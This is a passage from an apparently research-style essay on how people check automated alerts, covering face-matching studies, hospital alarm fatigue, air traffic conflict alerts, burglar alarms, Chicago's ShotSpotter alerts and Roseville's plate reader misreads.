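Papesh and Goldinger (2014), in *Infrequent identity mismatches are frequently undetected*, showed volunteers recent photographs beside student ID photographs that could be seven years older. Each volunteer judged more than 200 pairs. Medical Xpress (2014) reports that volunteers missed about 20 percent of mismatches when half the pairs were mismatched. They missed nearly half of the mismatches when only a tenth of the pairs were mismatched, as the previous section noted. Unlike the volunteers who searched for tools in Fleck and Mitroff's study, these volunteers kept missing rare mismatches even when they could correct their answers. This suggests they hadn't noticed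 the mismatches, which is harder to fix than accidentally giving the wrong response.

Other experiments haven't found a low-prevalence effect in face matching. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* lists two studies in which making mismatches rare had no significant effect on performance. In one of them, observers caught mismatches equally well whether these made up 2 percent or 50 percent of the pairs, even when the experimenters limited viewing time. Findings agree more on a subtler change. Several studies found that people became more inclined to answer "match" when most pairs did match.

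The earlier illustration, in which officers missed half of the false alerts that got past dispatch, is therefore a pessimistic case. But the imbalance needn't be extreme, since *You shall not pass* found the effect even when the rarer kind of pair made up 20 percent of the total. Fake IDs are far rarer than that in practice, so the paper concludes that laboratory experiments probably underestimate the errors. That conclusion doesn't apply where false police alerts are common.

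*Understanding face matching*, a review, reports that during long sessions people get worse at catching mismatches but stay about as good at recognising matches. Time pressure and lost sleep also impair the detection of mismatches in particular. These findings fit the prediction that overload leads to rushed checks, but the decline during long sessions could equally come from tiredness or boredom. Because people stay about as good at recognising matches, a supervisor who tested a tired dispatcher only on true alerts might see no decline.

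Years of experience don't seem to make people much better at matching faces to photographs. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, White, Kemp and colleagues (2014) asked Australian passport officers to compare live people with photographs. The officers accepted 14 percent of the photographs that showed somebody else, and were no more accurate than students. Papesh found that the task was also difficult for notaries, who check identity for a living, after testing more than 800 of them for *Photo ID verification remains challenging despite years of practice*. Weatherford and colleagues report that the security professionals they studied had limited awareness of their own error rates. An officer's confidence in having checked an alert properly is therefore poor evidence that the check was accurate.

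Comparing plates ought to be easier than comparing faces, because an officer can check a plate's few characters one at a time, and there is no equally simple way to decide whether two photographs show the same stranger. Error rates for faces therefore shouldn't be applied to plates, although the tendency to expect a match may carry over.

### Lookalikes chosen by software

In most face-matching experiments, people choose the mismatched pairs, whereas in police work software selects them because they look alike. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested how this affects the person checking. They used a task from the Australian passport office, in which software compares an applicant's photograph with more than a million others and lists the eight most similar faces. Staff look for an earlier passport that shows the same person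 under another name.

In the experiment, half of the lists included the true match. Thirty-six students each judged 300 lists and were right on 45 percent of the lists for adult applicants and 39 percent of those for children. A second experiment compared three groups on 180 lists, with a limit of 18 seconds per list.

| Group | Number of people | Lists judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
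| Passport staff who routinely review such lists | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

The reviewers checked about 60 such lists on an average working day, yet answering "not there" every time would have scored 50 percent, while catching no fraud. Length of service made no difference to accuracy. Individual scores ranged from 20 to 85 percent correct. The examiners chose the wrong face less often but overlooked true matches as often as everyone else. Only seven examiners took part, and the experiment couldn't show whether their advantage came from training, feedback or natural talent.

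People also made many errors on the lists with no true match, where the age of the earlier passport photograph could play no part. This is the most useful finding for live facial recognition. White and colleagues attribute the errors to the size of the software's search, because searching a million faces turns up better lookalikes than an experimenter could find by hand. False alerts from a street camera are much the same, since the officer sees only the confusing cases and not the thousands of people who looked nothing like anyone wanted. But officers at a live deployment consider one candidate and can walk up to the person, whereas passport staff had to choose among eight old photographs.

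White and colleagues also estimated that human error would halve the accuracy that the software achieved in benchmark tests. That estimate was for older software, Cognitec's DBScan 4.1, which put the right face among its top eight in about 90 percent of searches in a 2014 benchmark. Face recognition has since improved, while people have not, and modern systems are often much better than the average person, according to *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*. When officers disagree with a good system today, they are more likely to be wrong than they would have been in 2015, which makes it harder to say how readily they should overrule it.

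### When the answer arrives with the pictures

Unlike the passport software, which only ranked faces, a police alert declares a match. In *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, Fysh and Bindemann tested the effect of such declarations by adding a label to each pair of faces, presented as an algorithm's decision. The label was right on 60 percent of trials, wrong on 20 percent and "unresolved" on the rest. As automation bias predicts, people did better when the label was right and worse when it was wrong, even when the experimenters had told them to ignore it.

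Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, had 376 volunteers rate how similar two faces were. Some saw an earlier decision that they believed came from a computer, some saw one they believed came from a person, and some saw none. Seeing an earlier decision shifted volunteers' ratings, and its supposed source made no difference.

Two later studies suggest when the influence is strongest. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, found that people relied more on the algorithm's answer when masks hid part of the face. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* reports that people also relied more on automation when they were rushed. An officer checking a plate in the dark before a suspect car turns off the road would have both a poor view and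 little time.

When experimenters took their labels from a real face recognition system instead of inventing them, people who saw the labels were more accurate than people who did not. The findings above therefore don't show that people would do better without the software. If a correct label raises someone's accuracy by as much as a wrong one lowers it, labels help overall when they are right more than half the time.

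The labels in Fysh and Bindemann's experiment were right three times as often as they were wrong, whereas plate alerts in Roseville were wrong more than twice as often as they were right. Every plate alert also identifies the car as the wanted one, so alerts only push people toward accepting a match. In the face experiments, the labels could read "match" or "mismatch", which gave people at least some chance of seeing that the source could give either answer. A dispatcher sees only matches, because the software sends no message about the plates it has rejected.

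Participants in these experiments also worked alone, while a police alert may pass through a dispatcher before an officer sees it. Howard's experiment comes closest to that arrangement, and its result suggests that a dispatcher's confirmation could sway an officer as much as the computer's alert does. Taking the computer's answer off the officer's screen wouldn't remove the dispatcher's influence.

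## Workplace measurements from hospitals and air traffic control

Hospitals and air traffic control centres keep records that police departments mostly lack. A bedside monitor stores each alarm and the heartbeat that triggered it, so a specialist can decide later whether the alarm was true. Radar tracks and voice recordings show where two aircraft went and what the controller told the pilots. The staff are experienced, and someone may die if they ignore a true alarm. But researchers can't vary one factor at a time as they can in a laboratory, and a busy shift tends to bring more alarms, sicker patients and less time together.

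### Intensive care alarms

Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every monitor alarm for the 461 patients in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco over 31 days. Most of the 2,558,760 alarms were silent text messages, but 381,560 made a sound. That is 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes at each bed.

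Four nurse scientists then checked 12,671 heart rhythm alarms of six serious kinds against the stored recordings and judged 88.8 percent of the alarms false. One patient accounted for 5,725 of them, because the signal was weak in most of that patient's leads and the software didn't use the one lead where it was strong enough. Even if all of that patient's alarms were false, so were about 80 percent of the other patients' alarms.

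Many true alarms didn't need treatment either. Guidelines don't recommend drugs for a burst of ventricular tachycardia (a dangerously fast rhythm) that lasts under 30 seconds. After Drew and colleagues excluded one patient whose implanted device ended each episode, 168 true alarms for this rhythm remained, and only 12 were for episodes that lasted at least 30 seconds. Hospital researchers therefore often count "actionable" alarms, those that need a response, instead of true ones, so an alarm they class as non-actionable may still be true.

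The recordings also show how a careful check can fail. In 8 of the 51 false alarms for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers instead of pumping, only one of the seven leads was free of interference. The bedside screen displayed two leads, often not including the clean one. A nurse who looked at the screen would have seen what appeared to be a cardiac arrest, and had to print all seven leads to find out otherwise. An officer has a similar problem when the screen shows a clear plate but not whether the theft report is still current.

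Drew and colleagues counted alarms and did not count nurses' responses to them. Their figures therefore show how bad the alarms were, but not how the alarms affected anyone's attention.

### How quickly nurses respond

Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Association between exposure to non-actionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, used video from a children's hospital to study attention more directly. Nurses responded more slowly to a patient's alarms when they had recently received more non-actionable alarms from that patient. This is consistent with both habituation and learned distrust, but Bonafide acknowledged that the sample was too small to adjust for several influences at once. For example, a nurse who was unusually busy for two hours could get more alarms and also take longer to reach them. It is also not obviously a mistake to respond more slowly to a child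 whose last 40 alarms required no action.

A later, larger study by Bonafide, Localio and Holmes (2017), *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms*, examined more than 500 hours of video of 38 nurses caring for 100 children. According to HealthDay's *Chronic Alarm Fatigue Key Determinant of Response Time* (2017), almost all of the 11,745 alarms were valid but only 50 were critical. The median response time was 10.4 minutes, but nurses responded to the critical alarms in about a minute on average.

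Most of the ten-minute delay looks like triage. Nurses who had generally stopped noticing alarms would have been slow to answer all of them, but these nurses answered fifty alarms in an average of one minute. Fifty is a small number, though, and the average could conceal a few dangerous delays. The nurses must have had some way of telling which alarms mattered. On the San Francisco monitors, the most serious alarms beep continually and lesser ones beep once or twice. Los Angeles officers get less help, since the first information on their screen doesn't include the reason the plate is on the list.

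According to Fierce Healthcare's *Alarm fatigue*, nurses responded faster early in a shift, when they had only one patient, when they had less than a year's experience, and when they had already responded to an alarm that needed intervention. The effect of having one patient suggests that overload slows responses. The effect of a previous alarm that needed intervention looks more like a reversal of learned distrust, though the child may also have been sicker and the nurse rightly more worried. The slower responses of experienced nurses could reflect either distrust or skill at triage.

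*Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) gives one of the few numerical estimates of how the number of alarms affects how quickly staff confirm them, based on 396,011 alarms in three Swedish emergency departments. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm a high-severity alarm and 132 seconds to confirm a low-severity one. High-severity alarms took one second longer to confirm for every 128 extra alarms an hour, and low-severity alarms took one second longer for every 4.8.

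The two busier departments had an alarm every 30 seconds on average, or 120 an hour. If the relationship held at higher volumes, another 120 an hour would delay confirmation by less than a second for high-severity alarms and about 25 seconds for low-severity ones. However, confirming an alarm isn't the same as examining the patient, and staff may have confirmed alarms quickly just to stop the noise.

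Other hospital evidence is less reassuring. A review, *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, covers 48 studies of alerting, of which 30 reported mainly negative effects. In some of these studies, staff ignored alarms that could have signalled a deteriorating patient, or switched alarms off. The review's tally doesn't show how often staff stop responding to alarms that matter.

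### Repeated prescribing alerts

Prescribing software often shows a clinician the same message about the same patient repeatedly, so it is better suited to studying repetition than bedside alarms, which differ from one another. The study by Ancker and colleagues discussed earlier covered about 1.27 million reminders over three and a half years at community health centres in and around New York. Clinicians were 30 percent less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received per visit, and 10 percent less likely for each rise of five percentage points in the share that were repeats.

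Clinicians who had dismissed a reminder the first time dismissed 88 percent of its repeats, compared with 52 percent for those who had accepted it. The first decision shouldn't matter so much if repetition alone made clinicians less responsive. They seem to have made up their minds about a piece of advice and stuck to that decision, which is usually sensible when nothing about the patient has changed.

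Ancker and colleagues found little support for habituation, but their test was weak. Only six new reminders ran long enough to track. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for one of them, a flu vaccination reminder that probably lost its relevance as patients got vaccinated elsewhere. The researchers measured acceptance by the month, so they would have missed a response that faded during a morning and recovered overnight, as habituation can. They also cite a study in which responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50 percent to about 35 percent over 36 weeks.

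Ancker and colleagues found that workload made no difference, but they measured it by counting patients and visits per year. Those counts are a poor guide to whether a clinician was running late when an alert appeared. An officer's annual number of calls would be an equally poor guide to whether the officer was free when a plate alert arrived.

### Conflict alerts in air traffic control

Controllers' radar software issues a conflict alert when it predicts that two aircraft will soon be too close together, and a low-altitude alert when an aircraft is heading below the safe minimum for the area. Between 2002 and 2006, American accident investigators looked into 11 accidents in which controllers missed such an alert or did not act on it properly. At one facility, somebody had muffled the low-altitude alarm's speaker with paper and masking tape.

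The Federal Aviation Administration wanted to know what controllers normally do. In *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2007) matched 785 alerts with recordings of what controllers said to pilots and to each other.

| Type of alert | Alerts | No response from the controller |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict, en route | 231 | 62% |
| Conflict, near airports | 376 | 44% |
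| Low altitude, en route | 46 | 91% |
| Low altitude, near airports | 132 | 61% |

None of the unanswered alerts led to an operational error, the official term for letting aircraft get closer to each other or to an obstacle than the rules allow. Many of the flights were military, training or helicopter operations whose crews had arranged their movements with controllers in advance. Other alerts were too brief to answer. In en route airspace, 31 percent of the conflict alerts lasted 12 seconds or less, so either the controller had already dealt with the problem or there had never been one.

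When controllers responded to a conflict, they had spoken to the aircraft before the alert in 67 percent of cases. Those who first spoke after the alert often waited more than a minute, apparently to see how the situation developed. Measuring response time from the alert and counting only later actions would therefore have made attentive controllers look negligent.

Allendoerfer and colleagues nevertheless warned that so many needless alerts could desensitise controllers. They based this on research in other fields because their own data couldn't test it. They counted an alert as a nuisance if nobody responded and no error followed, so an alert that a controller overlooked would also count as a nuisance if no error followed. No error followed any of the 433 unanswered alerts, but that doesn't rule out a small risk. If one unanswered alert in 150 led to an error, a sample of that size would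 still contain no errors about 6 percent of the time.

Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, tested for a cry-wolf effect, in which false alerts lead people to distrust true ones. They used radar tracks from around 497 conflict alerts at five facilities to work out whether each alert was true, whether an aircraft then changed course, how long that took, and whether the aircraft came too close. They found that 47 percent of the alerts were false. Controllers at the facilities with the most false alerts didn't ignore more of the true ones or answer them later, and their aircraft didn't come too close more often. Wickens and colleagues concluded that the cry-wolf effect appeared to be absent. They too found that controllers often acted before the alert.

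This is the best field evidence against the idea that frequent false alerts inevitably make professionals ignore true ones. But it covers only five facilities, and other differences among them could easily hide a modest effect. Radar tracks also miss some responses. In the recordings Allendoerfer and colleagues studied, about 91 percent of the aircraft that got any response to a conflict got a spoken warning about other traffic, but only about a third got an instruction such as a turn or a climb.

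Controllers may be immune to an effect that slowed people down in the laboratory, likely because they watch the traffic themselves and don't depend on the alert to discover a conflict. Another likely reason is that they can often see why an alert is false. For example, the software may project that two aircraft will meet because it doesn't account for a turn that one of them is about to make. In one recording, a pilot asked why the published approach kept setting off low-altitude alerts, and the controller explained that somebody had programmed the wrong altitudes for the area around the airport. A controller who knows this can discount those alerts and still take the others seriously.

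Even so, if enough alerts are false, they must stop being worth having. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports that 313 of 315 conflict alerts in an area of West African upper airspace were false. The rate was far lower at all five American facilities, so their results can't rule out a cry-wolf effect at such extremes.

### What carries over to a patrol car

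The lesson that applies most easily to police is that missing or late responses don't reliably measure fatigue. Nurses and controllers left many alerts unanswered, or answered them late, for reasons unrelated to fatigue, and the same must be true of some officers.

The reassuring result from air traffic control applies less well to policing. A controller can spot a conflict before the alert, but an officer usually can't tell by looking that a passing car is stolen. Allendoerfer and colleagues cite research suggesting that people do better without an automated aid if it is right less than 70 percent of the time, but that is relevant only when people can do the job unaided. An officer who stopped using a plate reader with 29 percent precision would again find very few stolen cars.

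Officers can see why some alerts are false but not others. An officer who has seen the same B misread as an 8 every morning can discount that alert, as the controller discounted the badly programmed altitudes. Officers can't recognize a stale record this way, so distrust caused by stale records should be more likely to spread to every alert, although nobody has shown this in either of these workplaces.

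Controllers also find out quickly whether they were right to wait, because they can see whether the aircraft stay apart, and nurses can look at the patient. An officer who lets a flagged car go, however, rarely learns what happened to it.

Policing differs most from these workplaces in what happens when someone acts on a false alert. A controller gives a pilot an unnecessary warning and a nurse walks to a child who is fine, but an officer may point a gun at a family. Fear of an armed driver might make officers attend to an alert that a nurse would let wait, and also make them less willing to spend time checking it. Hospital and air traffic researchers have mostly measured how often people fail to respond, because that is the deadly error in their workplaces. Their results are much less useful for estimating how often a hurried person would accept a false alert and act on it.

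## Burglar alarms and gunshot detectors: alerts checked by going to the scene

Officers usually check burglar alarms and gunshot alerts by going to the scene, but finding nothing there doesn't prove that an alert was false. An officer who arrives late or searches briefly is less likely to find evidence of a crime, so alerts can appear to become less accurate just because officers are searching less thoroughly.

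### What police find at burglar alarms

Police have dealt with false burglar alarms for decades, and Salt Lake City's department began counting them in 1980. Sampson (2011), in *False Burglar Alarms*, a guide for the US Justice Department, estimates that 94 to 98 percent of alarm calls are false and that they make up 10 to 25 percent of all calls to American police. Answering a call takes about 20 minutes and usually two officers. Most false alarms come from users' mistakes, such as entering a wrong code or leaving a window open, or from poor equipment and installation.

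Some places do worse than that. Salt Lake City Police Department's *The False Alarm Solution* (2001), which the department submitted for a policing award, reports that officers answered 8,213 alarms in 1999 and wrote a report of any kind on 23 of them, or about one in 360. At 40 officer-minutes per alarm, officers spent about 240 hours answering alarms for each report they wrote. If true alarms occur at random, an officer who answers 200 alarms has a 57 percent chance of finding nothing to report.

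By the cost-benefit formula given earlier, answering every alarm is worthwhile only if reaching one that deserves a report justifies about 360 visits, even if a false alarm does no harm beyond the wasted visit. True alarms were even rarer in Atherton, a small town in California. Town of Atherton's *False Alarm Responses* (2018) lists 2,107 false residential alarms in 23 months and nine true ones in ten years. The last true one was in July 2015, so an officer who joined after that had never answered a true alarm there.

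Whether officers come to distrust every alarm should depend on how widely false alarms are spread across addresses. In the first edition of the guide, Sampson cited a study suggesting that 20 percent of alarm systems produce 80 percent of false alarms. Where that is true, officers could learn which addresses to discount. But the second edition adds that false alarms are much more widely spread in some places. In Salem, Oregon, 5,688 alarm calls came from 2,643 addresses, or about two each, so an officer there has little chance to learn which alarms are unreliable.

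### How strong is the evidence of complacency?

The claim that officers grow complacent about burglar alarms comes mainly from police themselves. Administrators in Salt Lake City worried that officers knew 99 percent of alarms were false and were putting themselves at risk when they checked buildings, but they offered no measurements of how officers searched. Their concern came partly from the deaths of at least four officers in the United States and Canada in accidents on the way to alarms, but those deaths are little evidence of how vigilant officers are at the scene. Sampson's list of costs includes traffic accidents and lost time but not complacency.

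*Burglar alarm response*, an advice column by former police chief Weinblatt, also says that officers easily become complacent because false alarms are so common. He tells them to wait for backup and not to endanger themselves by rushing to finish the call. His advice is plausible and suggests that police recognise the problem, but it can't show how many officers cut their searches short or whether they do so more as they gain experience.

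Officers in Salt Lake City took an average of 40 minutes to reach an alarm, and sometimes two and a half hours. The department had lowered the priority of alarms in 1992 to keep officers free for calls such as domestic violence, so an alarm could wait in a queue before any officer decided how seriously to take it. Sensible triage would be expected to cause such delays even if every officer searched carefully on arrival, so the delays are not good evidence that officers dismissed alarms.

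To measure complacency, researchers would need data on the search itself, such as how long officers stayed or whether they checked the back door. They would then have to compare how officers searched on their early alarms and their later ones, at similar buildings and on similarly busy shifts. Otherwise, an experienced officer's shorter search could reflect skill or a supervisor's pressure to take the next call.

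### Making somebody look first

Salt Lake City adopted verified response on 1 December 2000. Under this rule, police don't go to a burglar alarm until an eyewitness, usually a private guard, has seen signs of a crime. The department offered guards a three-hour course, where it instructed them to observe and report but not enter the building. If they found an open door or a broken window, they called the police. Officers still responded directly to robbery, panic and duress alarms, which a person sets off deliberately.

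The number of alarms that police answered fell by about 90 percent, according to Salt Lake City Police Department's *Verified Response*.

| Year | Alarms police answered | Alarms found valid |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 10,542 | 97 |
| 1999 | 8,236 | 23 |
| 2000 | 9,439 | 64 |
| 2001 | 898 | 5 |
| 2004 | 634 | 5 |
| 2007 | 635 | 8 |

About 99 percent of the robbery, panic and duress alarms that police still answered were false too. This helps to separate overload from learned distrust, since officers had far fewer alarms to answer but just as much reason to distrust them. The department at first reported that average response times to high-priority calls had fallen from five minutes to three. It later reported a smaller improvement of nearly one minute, a figure that included panic, robbery and duress alarms. Both figures fit the overload explanation, because more officers were free, but they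 don't show whether officers searched more carefully when they arrived.

When guards did call the police, there was usually a real problem at the site. Security Sales' *False Alarms Drop 88% in Salt Lake City* lists 31 requests from guards in the first three months, 15 for burglaries and 16 for doors that users had left open. Twelve of those burglaries came in January and February 2001, yet the table shows only five valid alarms for that whole year, presumably because the department's chart leaves out burglaries that guards had confirmed.

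Officers therefore went from answering alarms that almost never led to a report to answering guards' calls, which were right about half the time. The false alarms continued, but guards now answered them. A guard who has walked round 300 buildings and found nothing wrong has as much reason to rush the next check as an officer did. If the guard misses a break-in, the police may not hear of it until the owner discovers it.

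Las Vegas had introduced verified response in the early 1990s. Burglar alarm dispatches there fell from more than 100,000 a year to fewer than 10,000 in 2000, although the population grew from under 700,000 to over a million. Fontana, California, adopted the rule later. Hostetter describes a study of Fontana's county that found about 99 percent of burglar alarms were false and suggested verified response as the most effective remedy. Eleven police departments jointly recommended the rule in the Salt Lake City Police Department's *Verified Response Works in Our Cities*, though departments that had adopted it had an interest in calling it a success.

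The British police chiefs' association kept responding to older alarm systems at first but penalised the unreliable ones. After two false alarms in 12 months, a system got a slower response, and after five it got none until the owner fixed the problem and installed technology that could confirm an alarm. This approach doesn't penalise owners whose alarms work, as a general loss of trust in alarms would.

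Remote checks have worked less well than visits. Sampson reports that when alarm company staff listened to live sound from the building before calling police, 80 percent of alarms were still false in London, 82 percent in Salt Lake City, 92 percent in Burien, Washington, and 96 percent in Fremont, California. Requiring companies to telephone two numbers before calling police reduces false alarm calls by about 25 to 40 percent, but an owner in another city can't tell whether a burglar is in the house.

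### Does verification delay help?

Opponents of verified response object that a burglary victim has to wait for a guard and then for the police. They also argue that the public expects police to come and that police are better trained than guards. When Detroit planned a similar rule, Police Magazine quoted the objection that no alarm company had enough staff to carry it out.

Salt Lake City replied that victims were already waiting 40 minutes for police. Nine guard companies estimated that they could arrive in 3 to 15 minutes on average. Even if a guard took 15 minutes and police then took five, the total would be half the old wait. The companies wanted the work, so their estimates may have been optimistic, but the department later reported that guards arrived much faster than police had and that it caught a higher proportion of burglars at the scene.

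Whether guards respond faster than police depends on how quickly police already arrive. If officers reach an alarm in 10 minutes, a guard who takes 15 makes the response slower. Sampson suggests that verified response may be most feasible in populous areas because guard companies may struggle to cover scattered customers, although police are probably slow in thinly populated places too.

Opponents also said that crime rose after the change. SecurityInfoWatch's *Verified Response Law Isn't Working*, a column in a security trade publication, claims that Salt Lake City's crime rate jumped, but its own numbers show property crimes rising only 2 percent, from 15,530 in 2000 to 15,859 in 2005, while they fell nationally. Burglaries are a closer test of the policy, and the department's chart of FBI figures shows 2,169 in 2000, 2,512 in 2002 and 2,359 in 2006. That small rise could have many causes,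 and the city's figures alone can't show what would have happened if police had kept answering every alarm.

### Gunshot alerts in Chicago

Police treat gunshot alerts much more urgently than burglar alarms. Chicago's rules give them the same priority as a gun crime in progress and warn officers that one or more shooters may still be at the scene. The stakes justify responding to many more false alerts than would be justified for burglar alarms, but they also lead officers to arrive expecting an armed person.

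*The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (Chicago Office of Inspector General, 2021) examined 50,176 alerts from January 2020 to May 2021. Before police went out, an employee of ShotSpotter, the system's supplier, listened to each sound and judged it to be probable gunfire, so the results reflect the combined work of the software and a human reviewer.

Police recorded no outcome for 8,346 of the alerts. Of the other 41,830, officers found evidence of a gun crime in 4,556 cases, or 10.9 percent. They closed 29,480 with a code that means little more than "other police service". The code doesn't show whether officers searched for half an hour and found nothing, heard from a neighbour that the noise was fireworks, or only looked from the car before leaving.

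The other 89 percent were unconfirmed, meaning that officers found no evidence of gunfire. Some of these alerts may still have been correct, since an alert is false only if there was no gunfire. Someone may fire into the air, pick up the casings and leave before police arrive, or the casings may lie in a dark yard that nobody searches.

The absence of a 911 call doesn't settle whether a gunshot alert was false, either. Carr and Doleac, in 2016 research that the Inspector General cites, found that only 12.4 percent of shots-fired incidents in Washington, DC, led to a call. But they used ShotSpotter's data, so if some of those incidents were not gunfire, the true share of gunfire that residents reported would be higher.

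The share of alerts that officers confirm depends on two things. If *t* is the share of alerts that were really gunfire, and *e* is the chance that officers find evidence when it was, then the confirmed share *c* is

*c* = *te*, so *t* = *c* / *e*.

With *c* at 10.9 percent, very different levels of precision fit the Chicago figures.

| Share of real gunfire for which officers find evidence | Share of alerts that were gunfire |
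|---|---|
| 100% | 11% |
| 50% | 22% |
| 25% | 44% |
| 11% | 99% |

The true share of alerts set off by gunfire could be lower than even the 11 percent in the top row. The Inspector General counted charges such as unlawful possession of a handgun, and officers could find an illegal gun on someone who hadn't fired it. Working out the system's precision would require an independent record of real gunfire near the sensors, to show how often officers found evidence when shots had been fired.

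Officers' habits affect *e*. Suppose half of all alerts are gunfire and officers find evidence for 30 percent of the real cases, so they confirm 15 percent of alerts. If they become discouraged, search less thoroughly and find evidence for only 20 percent of the real cases, they will confirm 10 percent of alerts. The system will appear to have got worse even though its precision hasn't changed, which may discourage officers further.

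The Inspector General's monthly counts offer a rough check on whether this happened in Chicago. From January to May 2020, officers found evidence of a gun crime after 985 of 10,073 alerts, or 9.8 percent. In the same months of 2021, they found it after 1,314 of 16,009, or 8.2 percent. The drop could mean that officers were searching less carefully, that more alerts were false, that officers had less time for each alert, or that they left more outcomes unrecorded. The Inspector General's report doesn't give the length of searches or compare new officers with experienced ones, so its data can't separate these explanations.

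Gunshot detectors could overload police. The Inspector General cites research by Mares and Blackburn (2020) in St. Louis, where 911 calls about gunfire fell by about 30 percent after the sensors were installed, but police responses to reported gunfire rose by 80 percent overall. Crime did not fall significantly as a result.

ShotSpotter's maker, now called SoundThinking, argues in *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* that the Inspector General audited how police used the tool, not how well it worked, and that the data were incomplete. The company is right that the report can't establish the system's error rate. But because of the same gaps, the Chicago records can't show that the system is accurate either, and the Inspector General concluded that they didn't clearly demonstrate its value to police.

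The MacArthur Justice Center, a legal organisation that filed a court brief about the system, had also found that 85.6 percent of responses to alerts led to no criminal case report. It used the same city's dispatch data for an overlapping period, so its result checks the Inspector General's arithmetic but is not independent evidence that the alerts were false.

### When many alerts become grounds for suspicion

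The Chicago report also found that some officers cited the number of gunshot alerts in an area as a reason to stop or search someone, even when they weren't responding to a particular alert.

The Inspector General found 1,366 stop reports that mentioned the system but didn't share an event number with any alert, and read a sample of 72. Officers identified a specific alert in 13 of them. In another ten, they cited alerts in general as part of their reason for making the stop or for what they did during it. One of those ten stops led to the arrest of a man who ran from officers and threw a gun onto a roof.

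In another of the ten cases, a man crossing the street swore at officers and raised his middle finger. The officers noticed something heavy in his sweatshirt pocket and wrote that, because of the many alerts and gang activity nearby, they believed it might be a gun. They patted him down and found no weapon. In a third case, officers approached a badly parked car in an area they described as having a high volume of alerts. They patted down a passenger and searched the car, but found only an open bottle of brandy.

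Ten reports are too few to show how common this was. The sample consisted of one report from each of 12 districts in each of six quarters, so it doesn't reflect the number of stops in each district. It also included only reports that mentioned the system. Officers write these reports after a stop, partly to show that they had legal grounds for it. American courts don't accept presence in a high-crime area as sufficient grounds on its own, but they let officers take it into account. Some officers may have cited the alerts to justify stops they had already decided to make for other reasons.

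Learning to distrust alerts wouldn't necessarily stop them from influencing the decision. An officer may expect to find nothing at the next alert and still believe that a street with 50 alerts must be dangerous. That belief would be reasonable if the number of alerts closely tracked gunfire, but frequent fireworks could produce just as many, and alerts can be frequent only where the city has installed sensors.

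An officer who goes to the scene and finds no evidence closes the call, but the alert still counts towards the area's reputation. The next person police stop there has no way to challenge the alert.

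## Police records of plate reader alerts

A plate alert leaves better evidence than a gunshot alert, because anyone can compare the photograph with the list entry long after the car has gone. In recent records from three Californian cities, Roseville counted how often its cameras misread plates, Los Angeles examined what officers recorded after an alert, and Oakland counted alerts from a network that produced more than its officers could follow up. None of the three measured how carefully people checked alerts, or whether they became less careful over time.

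### Roseville's misreads

In 2023 and 2024, Roseville's plate readers produced 1,427 alerts for stolen or felony vehicles, and 1,011 of them were misreads. The Roseville Police Department calls the other 416 correct matches, presumably meaning that the plate in the photograph was the plate on the hot list. It doesn't say how many of those cars were still wanted. If some of the records were out of date, fewer than 29 percent of the alerts were true.

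The total averages about two alerts a day, few enough for the department to complete its six-step check, which starts when the dispatcher looks at the photograph and ends when the officer reads the physical plate. The first step should remove the misreads and leave about four correct matches a week for the later steps.

According to the department, no misread led to a stop or an arrest. This is weak evidence of how well dispatchers spot misreads, because a misread leads to a stop only if the dispatcher misses the error, officers find the car, and the officer looking at it misses the error too.

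A record of two years without a wrongful stop is compatible with fairly careless dispatchers. To illustrate with invented rates, suppose that officers find one in ten of the cars they look for and miss 5 percent of errors when they see the actual plate. If dispatchers let through 5 percent of the 1,011 misreads, the chance of no wrongful stops in two years is about 78 percent. If they let through 20 percent, it is still about 36 percent.

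Dispatchers may also have rejected some true alerts, since true alerts were rarer than false ones. If the department judged the alerts again for its analysis, it could compare those judgements with the dispatchers' original decisions. Its published figures don't include that comparison or how many of the 416 cars officers found.

Some weeks were much worse than average. In April 2025, a supervisor told Flock that 16 of the previous week's 17 flagged plates were wrong, according to records obtained by Business Insider and summarised by Davis Vanguard, a Californian news site. If 29 percent of alerts were still correct, chance alone would produce a week that bad about one time in 40. That week doesn't prove the cameras had got worse, because a supervisor is more likely to complain after a bad week. But a dispatcher who had worked that week would have had good reason to expect the next alert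 to be false.

Some misreads were obvious. Interia's *Policyjne kamery myliły tablice w 7 na 10 alertów. Protesty w USA*, a Polish account of the same records, describes a camera that confused a 3 with a 2. A dispatcher can reject such an error in seconds. Roseville police also complained of blurred pictures, which are more dangerous because someone who can't make out a character may accept the software's reading.

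### The plate that staff memorised

One Roseville driver's car set off at least six false alerts because the cameras kept misreading the same digit. Davis Vanguard reports that the cameras read a 9 as an 8, while Jalopnik reports the reverse. The owner agreed to remove a plate cover that officials thought might be causing the problem, but the false alerts continued.

Accounts also differ on how staff reacted. Jalopnik says officers know to ignore alerts for this plate. Sims, in *One California town found Flock's license plate cameras were wrong*, says only that a supervisor joked about memorising it, and Interia says dispatch staff had memorised it. All three rely on Business Insider's reporting, so they aren't independent. The accounts from Sims and Interia don't show that anybody ignored an alert, since a dispatcher can recognise a plate number and still look at the picture.

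Even if Jalopnik is right, this doesn't look much like habituation. Staff who had habituated would probably respond less to any alert with the same sound and layout, but these staff had picked out a single number and knew why it was wrong. The whole city also had only about two alerts a day, and habituation develops more slowly when alerts are far apart. So few alerts are unlikely to have overloaded the dispatchers, unless other work kept them busy.

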